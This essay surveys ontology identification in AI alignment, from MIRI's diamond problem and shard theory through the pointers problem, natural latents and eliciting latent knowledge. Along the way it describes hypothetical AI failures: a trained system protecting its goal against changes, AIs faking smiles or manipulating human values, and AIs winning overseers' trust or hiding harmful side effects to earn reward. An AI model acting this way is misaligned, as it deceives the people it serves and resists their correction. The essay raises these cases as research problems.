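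### Ways to find diamond in a model

Arbital's page discusses several approaches, with the expectation of combining them. One is to restrict the agent to hypotheses that people can read, such as dynamic Bayesian networks, which show how variables influence one another from one moment to the next. These networks can still describe a very wide range of worlds, and a goal could refer to causes inside them. The hope is that the best hypothesis in a rich enough language would already contain a category for diamond. But if the language fits the real world poorly, the simplest network may simulate another program that in turn simulates the world, as with AIXI-atomic's giant computer.

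If the programmers could read the computer's model, they could search it for diamond's structure. They could define carbon as anything made of six things of one kind near six of a second kind and six of a third, corresponding to protons, neutrons and electrons, and diamond as carbon bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron. They could repeat the search whenever the model changed, but they would need to guess in advance how the model might represent carbon. They would also be making an implicit value judgment, because requiring six neutrons excludes diamond made of carbon-14.

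Another approach is to show the agent labelled pictures and define diamond as whatever causes the pictures of diamonds. A picture has many causes, including the light, the stone and the pressure underground that formed it, so the definition needs a way to choose among them. Christiano raised a stranger objection, which Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* explains. A distant superintelligence could simulate many copies of our AI. If there were a million copies and the AI couldn't tell whether it was one of them, it might put its chance of being the original at about one in a million. The most probable cause of its pictures would then be whatever the superintelligence had chosen.

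The superintelligence never has to contact the AI, because the harm comes from the AI's own reasoning about it. An AI that doesn't model distant superintelligences is therefore safe from this. On Arbital, one participant doubted that an AI built with existing techniques would accept such an argument with extreme confidence. Yudkowsky replied that the AI might not be making an error. Simulating an early AI takes extremely little computing power, so a superintelligence with something to gain would have reason to run the millions of copies. The objection is speculative, but it applies to any goal defined by the most probable cause of the agent's observations.

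The agent could also ask its programmers whenever it was unsure, but its goal would then have to define who the programmers are. If the goal defines them as things made of carbon atoms, an agent that finds only quantum fields can't identify anyone to ask. Defining them through a particular webcam brings back the problems of goals over observations.

A commenter on the page was unconvinced, arguing that an agent that learned what a programmer is from experience could reuse the same mechanism under new physics, and its beliefs about programmers would probably adjust along with its other beliefs. The commenter thought the problem was largely an artefact of the diamond example, whose simplicity makes it tempting to specify a model of the world by hand. Everyone agreed that this approach would fail for human values, and the commenter thought it nearly as obvious that it would fail for diamonds.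 The commenter still accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world was a real problem.

According to Arbital, ontology identification is one of the problems that designers are more likely to avoid in practice. Programmers may be able to reattach the goal by hand each time the AI's model changes, if the AI uses fixed, known algorithms or if they can read the changes fast enough.

### Training a system to want diamonds

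Modern AI systems learn their concepts from data, and nobody writes them a utility function over atoms. Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, describes how ordinary training might produce an AI that makes a lot of diamonds. Turner presents the account as a story with invented details. It draws on shard theory, the view that training builds up many separate influences on a system's decisions, called shards, each active in certain situations.

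The system begins as a large model that has learned about the world, including diamonds, by predicting data and imitating people. Trainers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects that are not diamonds. Turner expects the simplest change that fits these rewards to use the model's existing concept of diamond. The trainers then set harder tasks, such as chess games and mazes with a diamond at the end, and each reward strengthens the same concept. Eventually the system understands its own training and protects its interest in diamonds, because losing that interest would mean fewer diamonds.

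No one has to define diamond exactly in this story, since the system is drawn to typical examples. But Turner still lists the ontology problem as an open question. The system might at first think of itself as a robot with a body and then discover that it runs across a server farm. It is unclear whether a desire to be "near" diamonds would still work then.

Soares (2022), in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem*, doubted that the training would work. Training only on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot, while tasks that require thought would also reward goals unrelated to diamonds. Even the diamond-related goals might be about glitter or being near diamonds, rather than making more of them. Once the system reflected on its conflicting goals, the result would depend heavily on how it resolved the conflicts.

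Turner agreed that the right shard might fail to form, but argued that a system already guided mainly by diamonds would reject any new goal that it expected to produce no diamonds. This reply assumes that the system's concept of diamond stays intact while its model of the world changes. Rewards can correct a drifting concept during training, at least in situations the trainers think to test, but afterward the system can check its plans only against its own concept.

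They also disagreed about what the exercise was for. Soares pointed out that MIRI's problem was to build an AI that definitely optimises for one simple thing, as a test of whether anyone knows how to give a mind a chosen goal. Turner had not tried to solve that problem, so he could succeed on his own terms without answering MIRI's question. He thought MIRI had been wrong to choose it, because an agent devoted to a single quantity is unnatural and extremely hard to make.

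A later commenter on Soares's post argued that language models had made identification easy, because GPT-4 could define diamond and relate it to a vast number of other facts. The commenter expected that network of facts to have only one good match with any other accurate ontology, and the match would show where diamond is in that ontology. Language models can indeed define diamond, which answers the complaint that nothing in the system is labelled. The claim of a single good match is less certain, since de Blanc's best map for a corridor of five places split the middle place almost evenly between two places in the old ontology. The commenter's draft of a diamond goal also had to specify how much carbon-14 to allow, and it left open how to train a system to pursue diamond itself rather than whatever its reward model wrongly scores as diamond.

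## How did the problem return as the pointers problem, and has it been solved?

A programmer can at least write down what diamond is, but most of what people want has no written definition, and the AI would have to find one in people's minds. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, took up this case in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), asking how an AI could serve a person's values when its model of the world differs from that person's.

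### Values over things that nobody observes

Wentworth models a person as a textbook Bayesian agent. The agent's world model is a network of causes and effects, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Most variables in the network are latent, meaning that the agent infers them instead of observing them directly. For example, it infers trees, cars and other people from the patterns of light that reach its eyes. Its utility function depends on these latent variables.

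The agent cares about the true values of those variables, not its own estimates of them. People want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy. They can also care about a stranger they will never meet or think about. This is possible because an agent never has to work out its total utility. If utility is a sum with one term per person, and an action affects only one person, the agent needs to compare only that person's term.

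Suppose an AI tries to learn these values by showing people pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. Some of the worlds contain a genocide in a distant country. People rank such a world low if they notice mass graves in the news footage, but otherwise they miss the killing. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news. It could ask people to rank its actions instead, but then they would have to predict the results, and some actions may not fit into their world model, just as genetic engineering would not have fit into a premodern person's.

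Watching what people do is not enough to identify what they value either. Any utility function over latent variables can be replaced with the average utility the agent would expect given each combination of actions and observations. The new function refers only to actions and observations, yet it leads to exactly the same choices. Suppose a parent values a child's happiness at 10 and unhappiness at 0, and believes that a smiling child is happy with probability 0.9 and an unsmiling child is never happy. Another parent cares only about smiles, and values a smile at 9 and no smile at 0. The two parents will always make the same choices. An AI that could produce convincing false smiles would fail the first parent while satisfying the second, and it could not tell from their past choices which parent it was working for.

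The latent variables in a person's world model feel to that person like pointers to real things. The pointers problem is to find out which features of the world, or of another world model, correspond to those variables, and what "correspond" means here. Sometimes nothing corresponds to them, and it is unclear, for example, what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts if there are no ghosts. Wentworth was more hopeful about trees, because the pattern occurs all over the Earth and even an alien could notice that examining one tree helps to predict the next.

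If the AI uses the person's world model, it inherits the mistakes in that model and predicts badly. If it uses a better model of its own, that model may lack the variables the person values. Wentworth considered this problem the main conceptual barrier to alignment at the time.

MIRI's diamond problem started from a definition that a programmer had written, and the difficulty was finding what matched it in the machine's model. The pointers problem has no written definition to start from. The ontology is in a person's head, and parts of it may be wrong. Designers also can't choose a human model that is easy to read, as they can with an AI.

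### Where the idea came from

Wentworth mentions neither de Blanc nor ontology identification in the text of the post. He took the name from posts by Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, but was not certain that Demski's posts were about the same thing as his. In a later review of the post, he traced the idea to his reading on the theory of the firm, an area of economics that deals partly with incentives inside companies. He had noticed that people sometimes can't tell how good an outcome was, even in hindsight. For example, someone who pays to have their name etched on a spacecraft leaving the solar system may never learn whether it is there.

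The most likely link to the older work is *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems faced by agents that are part of the world they act on. Discussing high-level models, Demski and Garrabrant cite de Blanc on ontological crises. They suggest that everything humans value exists only in such models, which would explain why our values survive new discoveries about atoms and quarks. In a footnote, they add that they would also like to know what happens to values when the high level itself changes radically.

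The survey covers de Blanc's problem and has a separate section called "Stable pointers to value". Demski later explained that "pointers" in the survey mainly concerned how to aim a system at human values without giving it a reason to manipulate them. The presence of both the name and de Blanc's problem in the survey is only circumstantial evidence that the later pointers problem came from it, since Wentworth credits Demski's posts and not the survey.

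One reviewer of Wentworth's post found the problem very similar to de Blanc's, except that de Blanc considered an agent changing its own ontology, while Wentworth considered an AI translating from a user's ontology. The reviewer thought the question was important but not especially new.

The reviewer also sketched a possible answer. People are always learning, so they have no single fixed world model. But suppose a person has a permanent rough outline of the world and a utility function defined on it. Each detailed hypothesis the person might come to believe includes a map from its own states to states of the outline. To score a state, the agent uses the map to find the matching outline state and takes its utility. This has the same form as de Blanc's U∘φ, but each hypothesis comes with its map, so the agent doesn't have to search for one after a crisis.

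AIXI-atomic also had to fit every hypothesis into a fixed format, and ended up believing in a giant computer made of atoms. The reviewer's outline is looser because it gives sets of possible probabilities instead of exact ones, so it can fit many different worlds. But two hypotheses might predict the same observations and map them to different states of the outline, one good and one bad. The reviewer left open what an agent could learn in such cases.

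### Depression as a hidden variable

Readers of Wentworth's post disagreed about which problem it described. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, answered that it was mainly *ontology mismatch*: even an AI that had extracted a person's values exactly would not know how to act on them, because they are written in a different ontology from its own. Demski separated this from four related problems:

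- **Amplified values:** people can't evaluate whole worlds, so designers need to say what it would mean to apply human values more thoroughly than humans can.
- **Compressed pointers:** designers can't write out all of human values, so they need a small amount of information from which a system will learn the rest.
- **Identifiability:** many utility functions fit the same behaviour. Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong that preferring simple explanations doesn't help, and can even select the right values with the sign reversed.
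- **Wireheading and manipulation:** an AI told to satisfy human values may find it easier to change them.

By this division, the hidden genocide is mostly a problem of amplified values, and the two parents are a problem of identifiability. The ghosts and the AI's dilemma concern ontology.

Demski's own example is depression. People talk about it as one hidden condition that causes a range of symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose humans could only think of it as a single condition, while an AI modelled all the links between the problems. The AI ought to be better than us at fighting depression, but its model has no variable for it. It should not just convince people that depression is cured, and it should not fall back on the human model, which would waste its better understanding.

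Wentworth treated the two ontologies as languages and looked for the most faithful translation between them. Demski thought this was close but not quite right, because there may be no good translation, and then the AI should recognise the failure instead of using the best translation available. De Blanc's method has this weakness because it always returns a utility.

Demski also doubted that people have a strong reason to want a translation. In Demski's view, they want an AI that they believe accurately estimates the thing they care about. For example, we might trust a psychiatrist with a Nobel prize for work on depression to judge how depressed someone is better than we can, even if we couldn't follow the psychiatrist's theory. Demski would have the AI maximise values using models that humans would trust in this way.

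This avoids having to translate between the two ontologies, but it depends on people trusting the right systems. We trust the psychiatrist partly because we know how people earn prizes and degrees. For an AI, Demski relies on people watching what it does and examining its design for signs that it is trying to fool them. An AI that was good at winning trust could satisfy the people watching it even if it didn't understand depression.

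Demski also revised the ghost example because some readers saw no difficulty in it. They reasoned that if there are no ghosts, nobody has to make them happy. In the new version, a community explains nearly all its morality, including honesty and the ban on killing relatives, by the need to keep its ancestors' ghosts happy. If its members learned that ghosts don't exist, they could keep their values and drop the explanation, keep only pleasures that never depended on ghosts, or try to sort out which values the belief had distorted. They might not trust their own first reaction, so even a perfect prediction of that reaction would not settle what an AI should do. One commenter argued that most of a person's motives don't depend on ghosts and would stay the same. That seems right for most people who believe in ghosts, but not for Demski's community.

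### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical condition under which one agent's latent variable must have a counterpart in another agent's model. They consider two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. The agents must agree on two parts of the environment, X₁ and X₂, which the paper calls observables, and assign the same probability to every combination of their values. The agents' latent variables may be completely different.

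Each agent's latent variable must also explain all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. Once we know the latent variable Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

This condition is called *mediation*. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses. According to the theorem, she has that guarantee if and only if hers also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that X₁ and X₂ are each enough on their own to determine it. A latent variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*.

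Their main example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring either of two separate chunks of the gas gives almost the same precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is redundant. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about one chunk from the detailed motion of the molecules in the other, so temperature also mediates.

The proof is short. Anything we can work out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone is information that X₁ and X₂ share. Bob's latent variable explains everything they share, so it must contain that information. For the other direction, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because once we know X₁, it can't tell us anything further about X₂. Alice's latent variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so Alice's must also be a function of X₂.

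The theorem also holds approximately, which matters because few real examples are exact. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias that is tossed 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. The same side nearly always comes up more often in both batches, and the bias explains any dependence between them. They calculate that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left about which side came up more often in the first batch, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

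De Blanc looked for the best map between two particular models. Here Alice can check her own concept before she knows anything about Bob's model beyond the shared assumptions. This partly solves the problem of de Blanc's temperature machine. Suppose two thermometers are in different parts of the region. If classical and quantum physics give the same predictions for both readings, and temperature is a natural latent over them, then anything in the quantum model that explains why the readings agree must determine the temperature. However, both models must describe the observables, so the positions of classical atoms would not work.

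### The corridor again

The theorem is less useful for de Blanc's corridor, according to a new calculation for this example. If the agent starts at the left end and steps right three times, the old model, which has four places, predicts that it will see the right end. The new model, which has five, puts it at place 4, where it sees neither end. These predictions differ, so the theorem doesn't apply to any set of observables that includes this reading.

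Alice and Bob need to agree only on the observables they choose, so we can choose easier ones. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start at either end. It looks, steps left and looks again. Both models predict either "left end" twice or "right end" followed by "neither". We can tell from either reading where the agent started, so the starting end is a natural latent, and "right end" must have a counterpart in the new model. But de Blanc's goal of reaching the right end was already the easy one to translate. The agent never visits place 3 in this experiment, so we can't use the theorem to settle whether place 3 should count as the second place from the left.

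This limit applies to more than corridors. An agent usually changes its model because the new one predicts better, so the two models must differ somewhere, and the theorem covers only the part where they match.

Redundancy also rules out some of the things Wentworth started from. If the observables are camera images, and real happiness and a perfect imitation produce the same images, nobody can tell from an image which one produced it, so happiness is not a natural latent over the images. It might be one over the states of different parts of a brain, but both agents would need to describe those states in the same way, and someone would have to establish that piece of shared ontology first.

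### What a guaranteed translation leaves open

Natural latents do not always exist, even approximately. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from either part alone and the two parts are independent given that quantity. Wentworth and Lorell add that the interesting cases are usually approximate. Even when a translation exists, the agents have to find it by working out which words refer to which natural latents.

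The published examples are also rather simple. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a June 2026 post by someone learning the theory, criticises big gaps in the literature and loose connections between the mathematics and the examples. The same few cases recur, such as gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, while friendship, loyalty and goodness hardly appear. The post proposes a set of test concepts, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness, but doesn't yet work through them. One reader doubted that even "chair" would qualify, because stools and aeroplane seats share little except that one person can sit on them. If that is right, whether two agents share the concept may depend on whether they both have a use for sitting. This criticism is a serious objection to treating the theorem as a solution for human values, though it doesn't refute the theorem itself.

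Translating what people want into an AI's concepts also does not make the AI pursue it. In a discussion of the pointers problem, one reader expected an advanced AI to understand well what people mean by their English sentences, and suggested treating how to make it care as a separate "motivation problem". The reply was that designers still have to locate the relevant variables to build a training signal from them. Suppose people reward an AI by pressing a button when they like its design for a fusion generator. The AI may know exactly what they want and still give them a design with side effects that they won't notice until after they have pressed the button.

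Work on trained models has run into the same problem. In their report on eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues wanted a model to reveal what it knows when its cameras show something false. They alternated between a "builder", who proposes a way to train the model to do this, and a "breaker", who looks for a case where it fails. They tried a simple baseline and then several ways of collecting richer training data, and concluded that none of them worked. The remaining counterexample was ontology identification, where the model might represent the world so differently from us that honest answers require a difficult translation. A commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification* pointed out that preferring simple reporters, the components trained to answer questions about what the model knows, could make matters worse. This preference might rule out the honest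 translator, which may have to interpret a very large and sophisticated model. Christiano and colleagues called the problem open in 2021, and the 2026 post on test concepts still lists knowing what an AI is thinking about at any given time as a hope.

Some people doubt that researchers should attack ontology identification directly. In the discussion of an AI that learns human values, the commenter who had questioned MIRI's priorities saw little point in solving special cases of the problem. They also suspected that inferring human goals was an ill-posed problem, and argued that the known ways around this relied on human behaviour and would avoid ontology identification too. The person who proposed the design replied that solving easy versions of ontology identification would be useful for concrete physical tasks, but became more inclined to look for methods that avoid it.

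An AI that imitates people, or plans using their world models, works well only if people can build models as good as the AI's own. Where they can't, the AI has to give up some of its better predictions or find a way to connect those predictions to what people value.
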